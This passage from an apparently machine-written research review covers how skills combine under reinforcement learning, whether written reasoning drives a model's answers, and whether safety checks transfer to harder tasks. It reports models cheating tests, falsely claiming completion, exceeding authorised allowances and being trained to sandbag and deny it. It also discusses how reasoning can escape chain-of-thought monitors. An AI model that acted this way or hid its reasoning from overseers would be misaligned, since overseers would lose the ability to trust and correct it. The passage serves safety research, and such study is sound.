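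| Task | Overlap, Qwen to Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The same conversion thus left the computation for names in the later layers but moved the computation for Countdown close to the start of the network. Ablations support both findings. On the names task, disabling the connections that the two models shared cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while disabling the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4 per cent. On Countdown, disabling the early-layer connections did more damage than disabling random or later ones.

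The evidence for relocation is stronger than for preservation. An overlap of 0.193 is low even for the names task, and in the Qwen pair, infilling has a higher overlap despite moving ten layers earlier. The shared connections on the names task may also matter more only because they tend to have the highest scores. A transfer test like the one on Llama-7B would show whether the old circuit still works in the converted model, but Kong, Lee and Jo did not report one.

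They also point out that conversion changes the training data, the objective and the way the model produces text all at once, so they cannot tell which of these moved the computation. The Countdown results cover only the 20 per cent of problems that both models solved. Even with these limits, finding one skill in the same part of the network after training is little evidence of where another skill will be.

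### Combining skills or amplifying them

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks that combine several skills. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model new ways to combine skills or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. In three studies, researchers tested this with artificial tasks, so they knew which combinations the model had already practised.

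In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues invented biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to recall some facts from memory and read others from the prompt. The combined task required both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's chief editor, while the model must recall who the editor's business partner is and what that person does. The model wrote out its steps.

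Supervised fine-tuning alone gave these results on the combined task, in per cent:

| Training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate skills | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| The combined task | 90 | 76 | 18 |

An appendix gives 8 instead of 18 for what appears to be the same test. With either figure, the model trained on the combined task did worst where it had no familiar pattern to follow.

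The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 12,800 combined questions. Accuracy nearly doubled at all three levels if the model had first learned both separate skills. A model that had learned only one of them did not generalise well, and neither did models that had started with a little training on the combined task. These last models had about the same accuracy before reinforcement learning, so the prior skills mattered more than the starting score.

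To separate combination from amplification, Cheng and colleagues gave each model up to 512 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities, the model from before that training should catch up with its later version given enough attempts. The model trained on the combined task caught up by about 32 attempts. The model trained on the separate skills was still clearly behind after 512. The researchers interpret this as evidence that reinforcement learning had created a new ability.

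That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the right chain on each attempt has only about a 5 per cent chance of producing it in 512 attempts. The gap shows that correct chains were rare before reinforcement learning, but they may still have been possible.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a study from June 2026, offer a calculation that helps explain how both descriptions can be right. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of the model's attempts, and that attempts with the step succeed more often than attempts without it by Δ. Among successful attempts, the share that contain the step is higher than p by

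p(1 − p)Δ / (overall success rate)

If the step appears in 10 per cent of attempts, and attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time with it and 10 per cent without it, the overall success rate is 14 per cent. The step then appears in 36 per cent of successful attempts, so rewarding success makes it more common. This works only if the step already appears in some attempts.

Reinforcement learning makes individual steps more likely, but the resulting chain can be new in practice. A chain of unlikely steps almost never appears until the individual steps become reliable, as in the curriculum calculation by Bu and colleagues.

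The calculation also shows why rewarding only the final answer may not be enough. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove that models learn a combination efficiently from such rewards when correct intermediate steps give a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse combination, and in some cases whether it does depends on the quality of the starting model.

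### Why practice on isolated skills may not transfer

Kong, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked examples that applied three functions in a row, drawn from a set of 24 that transform a string of characters. They then applied reinforcement learning for 300 steps. Accuracy on new combinations of four functions was 4.8 per cent before reinforcement learning, 14.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 42.6 per cent after reinforcement learning on combinations of three.

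When eight functions were removed from the reinforcement learning data, adding them back on their own barely improved accuracy on longer combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. When four functions were instead missing from the earlier fine-tuning, accuracy on new three-function combinations reached 36 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 55 per cent when none were missing. The model had to learn the component skills and also practise passing the result of one to the next.

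*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found the same asymmetry on computer science tasks. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the last. Practice on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, while practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The gap was widest on problems that split into branches and later merge, where models that had practised single operations performed each operation nearly perfectly but solved almost none of the longer problems.

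He, Li and colleagues explain this with a bound:

chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × error rate on isolated tasks

C measures how poorly the isolated tasks cover the situations that arise in the combined one. At best, it equals the number of steps, so a 1 per cent error rate allows up to a 10 per cent chance of failure over ten steps. C is larger when the combined task often leads to situations that are rare in isolated practice.

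Their extreme case is a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order and gets only the last insertion wrong. It gets 95 per cent of the single insertions right but fails the full task every time. Branching problems also require the model to choose which of several possible steps to do next, which isolated tasks never do. Accuracy on isolated tasks then sets no limit on the failure rate.

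In the other direction, a model that reliably completes whole sequences must usually get the first operation right, and that operation is itself an isolated task. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a small test on tool use, where training on requests that need one function call did not transfer well to requests that need several.

### Where the three studies differ

Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching separate skills before the combined task, while Kong, Liu and colleagues got better results when even the first stage of training used combinations. The main reason may be that they define a separate skill differently. In Cheng and colleagues' biography study, questions that drew only on memory or only on the prompt already required chaining two to five facts, so the model had practised combining steps and only had to learn to switch between the two sources. In the other two studies,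 a separate skill was a single operation whose result was not passed to another step.

The studies also varied different stages of training. In the biography study's main comparisons, Cheng and colleagues varied the supervised stage and always used combined questions for reinforcement learning. The other two studies found poor transfer when reinforcement learning used isolated skills. All three are thus consistent with a sequence in which a model first learns the components and then practises combining them.

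A third difference may explain why reinforcement learning added so little to the model that started on the combined task. Both of that model's training stages drew on the same pool of combined questions. Kong, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped least on new combinations when the supervised stage had already covered the combinations used in reinforcement learning, and most when the two stages had no combinations in common.

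The benefit of combined practice also appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on prompts that join two existing problems. On test prompts that join three, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent.

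This evidence is mostly behavioural, so it cannot establish that a model reuses its old internal mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues come closest by analysing mistakes in the model's written solutions. Before reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of the errors they analysed were in reading facts from the prompt, usually early in the solution. Afterwards, 70 per cent were in recalling facts from memory, usually near the end. This shows where the written solutions improved, but the model could produce the same written step with its old circuit or a new one. The researchers leave identifying the attention heads involved to future work.

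A direct test of reuse would extract the circuit for one string function before reinforcement learning, then check whether that circuit is still faithful when the trained model applies the function in the middle of a chain. Park and colleagues found a small number of new heads during reinforcement learning, which would fit reuse. But they studied competition mathematics, where nobody knows exactly which skills a problem combines or which of them the model had already learned.

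## Written reasoning on easy and hard problems

Many of the models in the previous section solve problems by writing out their steps. A model may answer an easy question in one pass through its layers but, on a harder one, write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes. If the written steps contribute to the answer, researchers can read part of the mechanism in the text.

### Sending results back to the first layer

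Within a pass, results only move to later layers. Suppose a 40-layer model is completing the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and has identified Texas by layer 25. It has 15 layers left to find the capital. If it writes "Texas" instead, the word enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can use all 40 layers to find the capital.

Writing down the bridge entity should also remove the need for a second copy of each fact in the upper layers, a need that held ordinary transformers back on two-hop questions. The second lookup can then start from the first layer and use the same copy as the first lookup. A model could answer a long chain of questions by reusing its one-hop mechanism at each step, so the solution as a whole would extend that mechanism.

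Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how much a model can do before it has to write something. Opaque serial depth is the number of simple operations that must run one after another between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

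For Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate

opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. This gives 11,522 for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for the model's maximum of 131,072. A text 128 times as long therefore adds only about 1 per cent, whereas every token the model writes starts another full pass.

These figures are upper limits, since a better arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer operations. They are also counts of elementary arithmetic operations, and looking up one fact takes many of these, so they don't measure how many reasoning steps fit into a pass.

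The limit depends on the network's design. Ignoring some smaller factors, a transformer's opaque serial depth grows with its number of layers, L. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, can reach a depth of L + T, where T is the number of tokens. If a model reasons by feeding unreadable vectors back into itself instead of words, the depth is L multiplied by the number of vectors. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens or vectors, the three depths are 60, 10,060 and 600,000.

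### The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, many of them at AI companies, based a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through the text at some point, and that models tend to use words in their ordinary meanings because they learn from human writing. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead, probably take a lot of reasoning. An automated monitor that reads the text and flags suspicious behaviour would therefore be able to read some of the reasoning behind them.

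Readable reasoning is an unusual safeguard because it could be more reliable on harder tasks than on easy ones. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning and tasks on which it merely tends to. On easy tasks, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was harmless, because the model could have done the relevant reasoning internally.

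The researchers note several limits to the argument. On a hard task, the text has to contain some of the reasoning but not necessarily all of it, and the missing part could be what a monitor is looking for. The words may not keep their ordinary meanings, particularly if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward a model for reasoning that people can follow. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. As models become able to do more within a pass, fewer tasks will be hard enough for the argument to apply.

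The argument also does not establish where the threshold lies. Researchers cannot find it by comparing the number of steps in a problem with the number of layers, because the work on easy-to-hard training showed that four dependent lookups can in theory fit into three layers.

### Changing one written step

A model's answer may not depend on the solution it writes out. Jia and Mu tested this at different levels of difficulty in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026). They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In one of their examples, a girl who has 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8. The altered step says that she buys 7 and has 12. If the model then answers 12, the text has determined the answer. If it answers 8, it has either corrected the mistake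 or ignored it.

The method resembles activation patching, but it alters a sentence instead of an activation. Jia and Mu altered steps a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the solution. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks), they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

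The table shows how often the models continued to a wrong answer, in per cent, with their normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Within each model, the altered step did more damage where the model was normally less accurate. On GSM8K, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer anyway, so the written step had little influence on the result. An AI judge sorted the harmless cases into those where the model corrected the error and those where it ignored it. This division is unreliable because the share classed as ignored ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

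The figure for BBH is probably too high. Two people checked 500 of Gemma's continuations and agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they put the rate at 24 per cent on BBH, compared with 44 per cent under the study's own labels. Their rates were 15 per cent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The three benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

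### Separating difficulty from the kind of change

The comparison between datasets has another weakness, because GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with altered numbers. Jia and Mu consider a comparison within MMLU their cleanest evidence. All 29 subjects they compared use the same four-option format, and they inserted the same kinds of false statement in each. Gemma followed the false statement in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts.

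They also ran the missing combinations, with false statements on GSM8K and altered numbers on harder tasks. Gemma's rates on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH were as follows, in per cent:

| Change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Altered numbers were 16 times as likely to make the answer wrong on the harder arithmetic. The size of the error made little difference, since adding 1 to a number had nearly as much effect as more than doubling it.

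The additional runs brought the total to 28,584 continuations. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all of them, with four levels of difficulty. They attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation the model explains to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of change. But the published rates imply that the model explains only about 11 per cent of the total variation, so difficulty is a poor predictor of what happens after any one altered step.

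The kind of change can matter despite the 0.8 per cent figure. On multistep arithmetic, altered numbers did more damage than false statements, by 46 percentage points. A wrong number becomes an input to the next calculation, while a false remark about the answer does not. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, altered numbers did slightly less damage.

### What it means to follow the text

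These results show that a written step can control an answer, but not that the model needed to write it. Questions in global facts mostly ask for statistics about the world, which a model either remembers or doesn't. This subject still had one of the highest rates, so long chains of dependent steps can't be the reason. More likely, the model was unsure of the answer and accepted what was written. This is difficulty from rarer content, not compositional difficulty. The multistep arithmetic result fits the argument from serial computation better, because there the model seems to use the written number as working memory.

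A low rate is ambiguous too. In the apple problem, the original question still contains the 3, so Gemma could read the number again and redo the sum. The model may normally use its written total and fall back on the question only when the two disagree. As with coexisting mechanisms, a model can use a step even when it could do without it.

Jia and Mu also distinguish whether the text drives the answer, which their experiment tests, from whether it reports the computation inside the network, which the experiment does not test. A model could calculate 5 + 3 internally and write an accurate account that has no influence on its answer. It could also write a sentence that controls the answer but leaves out why it chose that sentence. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models that had used a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

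A probe could predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would follow an error, with up to 86 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers shifted the activations along the direction that a probe had found, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Shifting them along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error. The probes therefore find a sign of what the model will do, but don't identify the mechanism that determines it.

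Jia and Mu also used only problems that the model had originally solved, which excluded a larger share of BBH than of GSM8K. The model may have only just solved many of the remaining BBH problems, so almost any disturbance could cause a mistake. The largest model in the study had nine billion parameters.

### A partial offset from reasoning training

The DeepSeek model in the first table is distilled from a larger reasoning model. It followed errors much less often than the other two, even on BBH, where its normal accuracy was only 20 per cent. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training makes a model more likely to check its work, which partly offsets the effect of difficulty.

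The DeepSeek model followed errors less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, and it was also more accurate on MMLU. They describe these results as out of order, but the account predicts that a model will follow errors more often where it is less accurate, as DeepSeek did.

The comparison with the other models is less reliable. The researchers altered steps in the solution that DeepSeek's model writes after its long reasoning section. If that section was still in the input, the model could have recovered the right answer from it without checking the altered step. They also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and changed the mix of problems. The division between corrected and ignored errors is also unreliable, so the low rates do not show that the model noticed the mistakes.

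### Harder problems solved without writing

If reliance on the text depends on how hard a problem is for a particular model, a more capable model should rely on the text less for the same problem. The results for Gemma and Llama fit this prediction, since Gemma was more accurate on all three datasets and followed fewer errors on each. Korbak and colleagues likewise expected that fewer tasks would require written reasoning, and by late 2026 there was evidence that this was happening.

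In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports that several properties that make models easier to monitor have weakened. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than AISI expected.

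One of the tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models that AISI had tested solved problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes.

Both times estimate difficulty, and neither can be converted into a number of dependent steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for a method that a model recognises at once, or trying one by one several approaches that a network can explore in parallel. The result is therefore compatible with a limit on serial computation, but it means that a model can solve some problems that are hard for people without writing out its reasoning.

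In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when the base model (the model after pretraining) has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture had a similar effect. They call the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for how well a monitor would work, but they expect written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. A post on the forum LessWrong, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with this ability.

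A link with pretraining makes sense, because pretraining scores a model on what it can predict in a single pass. Anything useful that the model learns to work out within that pass lowers its perplexity. But the correlation alone doesn't show what has changed inside the model. A model with lower perplexity might fit more dependent steps into a pass, or it might know more facts and methods and so need fewer steps.

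Architecture may also have contributed in Astra's case. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, like the small networks that repeated their layers to follow longer chains of facts. A model that ran 40 layers three times between written tokens could perform as many successive operations as one with 120 layers. AISI's figures for Astra and earlier models do not separate any effect of looping from the effect of better pretraining.

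*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra seems to resolve elementary steps internally and write down only the crucial ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, on artificial tasks, frontier models can already do some reasoning that does not appear in the text. If a newer model does internally some steps that an older one writes out, their written solutions to the same problem may look quite different even though both models take the same steps. The written solutions alone would then be a poor way to tell whether the newer model has replaced the older one's method.

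Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to publish the results. When researchers raised concerns about Astra, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written that paper with Korbak. Pachocki also co-wrote OpenAI's study on the causes.

Developers can also change how much a model writes without changing what it can do internally. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (October 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. Another AI model rated the text from 0 to 4 for whether it contained all the reasoning needed and whether a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science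 questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics.

The researchers then trained the shortened model to write reasoning that carries more information about its output. On GPQA-Diamond, this restored 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it restored only 24 per cent. The shortened model had therefore learned to omit some reasoning that further training could bring back.

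## Whether safety checks on simpler tasks hold for harder ones

Developers often check a model's safety on simple tasks, then train it further or give it harder work. If they rely on the earlier check, they assume that a property the model had on the easy task remains after training extends its skill.

A model that refuses every request for help with a crime may not refuse when it must combine several passages to discover the criminal purpose, even if it has become better at piecing together information from long documents. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model that had received extra safety training. Both had a perfect safety score when the text stated the harmful goal directly, but they were less reliable when they had to assemble the goal from fragments. This test comes close to isolating compositional difficulty,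 but it measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the models' refusal mechanism had changed.

### What reuse, extension and replacement imply

A safety check can fail on harder tasks even if the model reuses the same component, because that component can receive different inputs. For example, a refusal mechanism that responds to signs of harm in the user's request would be triggered by a direct request. If the clues are scattered, the model might recognise the goal only halfway through its reasoning, and the mechanism might never be triggered. The one-column lookahead that models use for addition is a documented case of reuse leading to failure on harder problems.

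When a mechanism is extended, the new steps can change what happens to an old result. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to follow the refusal signal in several reasoning models. The signal was present early in their reasoning but dropped sharply before the answer. The paper's hypothesis is that most attention heads pass the signal on, while certain heads weaken it. If so, the model still produces a refusal signal, but later steps keep it from determining the answer.

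Extending a task can also lead to violations that no single step reveals. Suppose an agent may make ten paid requests in total, but makes six from each of two accounts. A check that covers one account at a time would miss the violation.

If a different mechanism takes over on harder tasks, the old evidence no longer covers the mechanism in use, but the safety property may still hold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a copy of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests because its creators had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. The researchers then trained it to avoid activations that probes classified as harmful. The resulting models gave much less harmful help, although they explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. For example, one responded to a question about how to make a bomb with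 a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Removing the refusal direction from ordinary Llama raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing the same to the probe-trained models changed their scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, so their safety did not depend on the usual refusal mechanism. But many of their answers were garbled, so whatever made them safe was an imperfect substitute for that mechanism.

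### New tasks, harder tasks and more capable models

A safety check can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A new task may need no more steps than the old one but use different tools or rules. The same task may be easier for a more capable model, but that model is a different network, which the old check did not cover. Most studies vary only the difficulty, the type of task or the model, so a good result when one changes is weak evidence that the check will hold when the others do.

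In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part, such as giving the same wrong answer every time, and a part that varies between attempts. In every task and frontier model they measured, failures became more erratic as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more erratic. A check that looks for a consistent bad tendency on short tasks could therefore miss the kind of failure that is common on long ones.

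Some dishonest behaviour also seems to become more common as tasks get harder. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But impossible tasks are an extreme case because they leave no honest way to succeed, so these figures don't show how quickly the behaviour increases with difficulty.

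### Imitating a safe teacher

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour can be harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them, even after perfect training.

Their mathematical argument concerns a simple control problem. A controller repeatedly observes a system, such as a vehicle that has drifted off course, and corrects it. The task specifies how much each kind of deviation matters. An ordinary controller minimises the average cost under random disturbances, while a safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

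The researchers compare how sharply the best controller changes when the task changes slightly. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If changing a task setting by 0.1 can change the controller by as much as 0.2, but never more, the constant is 2. A high constant generally makes a relationship harder to learn from examples, because the right controller for one task is a poorer guide to the right controller for a similar one. Under certain conditions, they prove that

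Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(ordinary)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest share of a deviation that remains after one time step without correction, ‖B‖ is the strength of the controls, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when corrections are penalized less. The factor α is at most 1, and is highest when the same part of the system recovers most slowly, has the strongest controls, and has its corrections penalized least.

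If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1 / (6‖A‖). When 5 per cent of a deviation remains after each step, the constant for the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as high. When 20 per cent remains, the multiplier is 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee any disadvantage for safety. With these values, the proof covers only systems that settle quickly on their own, because it does not apply when more than about 26 per cent remains. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for safe controllers, even when the proof's conditions did not hold.

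They then trained networks to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows the average distance between the student's output and the teacher's, which is comparable only within a setting:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 145 |
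| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated aircraft to target positions. On the training targets, the error was about twice as large with a safe teacher, but the difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' criterion. On new targets, the error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher.

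In the customer-management experiment, a one-billion-parameter language model learned to create and edit records by copying GPT-5.2. The safe teacher followed rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On new tasks, the model's error rose by 1.2 when it had learned from the unsafe teacher and by 9.5 when it had learned from the safe one.

These errors measure how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's, not how much harm they cause. A quadcopter, for example, can leave its teacher's path without entering a banned area. In the customer-management task, only the teacher's input included the safety rules, so the student also had to infer them from the teacher's actions. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only imitation and that other kinds of training may generalise differently.

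### Safety training that partly transferred

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) used another kind of training and found much better transfer. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on simulated workflows by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from their own attempts. The instructions stated the rules, but breaking one could earn more than any permitted strategy. In one workflow, the agent completed computing jobs either locally or through external requests, up to an authorised allowance. Exceeding the allowance let it complete more work.

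One version of the model received only the reward for its work. Another also lost one point if it broke a rule at any stage. Following the rules is the best strategy whenever the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. In one workflow, the best permitted run earned 0.87 and a run that broke the rules earned 0.91, so a one-point penalty was more than enough.

Shen then tested the models on new tasks with different allowances and wordings, and counted runs that broke a rule and earned more than any permitted run could. The model trained with the penalty had 1 such run in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained only on the work reward and 10 for the starting model. The safety training also carried over to a new rule that gave each account its own allowance. The penalty-trained model had 3 such runs in 96 attempts, compared with 75 for the model trained only on the work reward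 and 15 for the starting model. Counting all violations, including those that earned no more than a permitted run could, the penalty-trained model broke the new rule 15 times.

It was less reliable on workflows where the rules changed midway. In these, the agent had to finish some work and publish the result with up-to-date test evidence and approval. The table shows the share of attempts that finished the task without breaking any rule, in per cent:

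| Workflow | Starting model | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and approval rules change | 67 | 53 | 89 |
| The same, plus changing permission to use an outside service | 42 | 45 | 56 |
| Changing rules, warehouse setting | 77 | 52 | 88 |
| Changing rules, financial setting | 56 | 33 | 83 |
| Changing rules, manufacturing setting | 58 | 35 | 83 |
| Changing rules, public-services setting | 27 | 33 | 46 |

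The penalty-trained model completed the work correctly in all of these attempts, so its only failures were in following the rules. As in the imitation experiments, its ability carried over better than its safe behaviour.

The drop from 89 to 56 per cent would be expected if combining requirements weakens the effect of safety training. But the starting model also did worse on the combined workflow, so part of the drop is due to that workflow being harder to do safely. The penalty-trained model's advantage over the starting model shrank from 22 percentage points to 14.

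Extra steps cannot explain the public-services result, because the four settings in the table used the same underlying tasks, with only the descriptions and tool names changed. In a more complicated public-services workflow, where an approval created new obligations, the penalty-trained model succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, a higher rate than in the simpler workflow. The number of combined requirements therefore does not reliably predict where the transfer stops.

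Transfer was weakest between different kinds of work. Shen used the penalty to train one model only on repairing software and publishing valid test results. The model broke no rules in 48 attempts at that task, so a developer who checked only repairs would have found no problem. On new tasks that involved allocating a limited budget, it broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the starting model. A model trained on repairs without the penalty broke them in 46. On the new tasks, the penalty mostly prevented training from making the model worse, but did not make it safer than it was before training.

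Shen's results come from one small model, and the study did not examine its activations. The results do not show whether the model used one mechanism to compare its actions with the rules or learned separate habits for different kinds of work.

### Probes from easy examples to hard ones

Checks on a model's internal activity involve the same inference. A probe may detect false statements or harmful content on simple examples, and a developer may then use it to monitor harder work. Researchers often measure such probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

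*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reported an encouraging early result. It used models that gave untruthful answers when the prompt contained the name Bob instead of Alice. Probes trained only on easy examples with Alice's name did slightly worse on hard ones than probes trained on all her examples. They also recovered much of the truth on hard examples with Bob's name, where the model's own answer was wrong.

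*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on three harder factual tasks, whatever the wording of the prompt. One of these tasks involved lists of five cities, and even probes trained on it had an AUROC of only about 0.8, compared with nearly 1 for probes trained on another of the harder tasks. Shortening the lists to three cities hardly helped.

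The two results may be compatible. A hard example of a familiar question may require the same operation as an easy one, while a statement about a list requires the model to combine several facts. The probe may therefore fail to carry over when a harder task adds operations.

Probes can also fail when the kind of falsehood changes, even if the questions get no harder. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that training after pretraining moved the representations of the two apart.

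### Lie detectors across models and training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors across 31 open models with two billion to one trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, with instructions either to lie or to be honest. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

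This result comes from varying the model while keeping the task much the same. It may mean that more capable models represent their own lies more clearly when they answer trivia questions, but it does not show that detectors would also work on harder tasks. The researchers had also asked the models to lie.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Some acted on a belief about the user's gender, for example, while others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions asked in English. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was denying. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it correctly leaves alone:

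| Detector | What it uses | Requested lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
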